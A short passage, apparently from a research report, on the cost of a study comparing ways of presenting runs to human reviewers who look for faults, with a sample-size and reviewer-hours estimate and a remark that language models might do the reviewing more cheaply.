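The main obstacle is the amount of skilled reviewers' time a study needs. Comparing two views takes about 93 independent verdicts on faulty runs per view to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of faults found, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing five views, with as many clean runs as faulty ones, would take 930 reviews. At half an hour each, that is 465 hours of work. Half an hour is the shortest time that the researchers interviewed for Atlas said they needed to understand a run. The total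 would be higher if each person reviewed several runs, because one person's verdicts are not independent. Language models could do most of the reviewing for much less money, but a smaller study would first have to show that the same views help both models and people.
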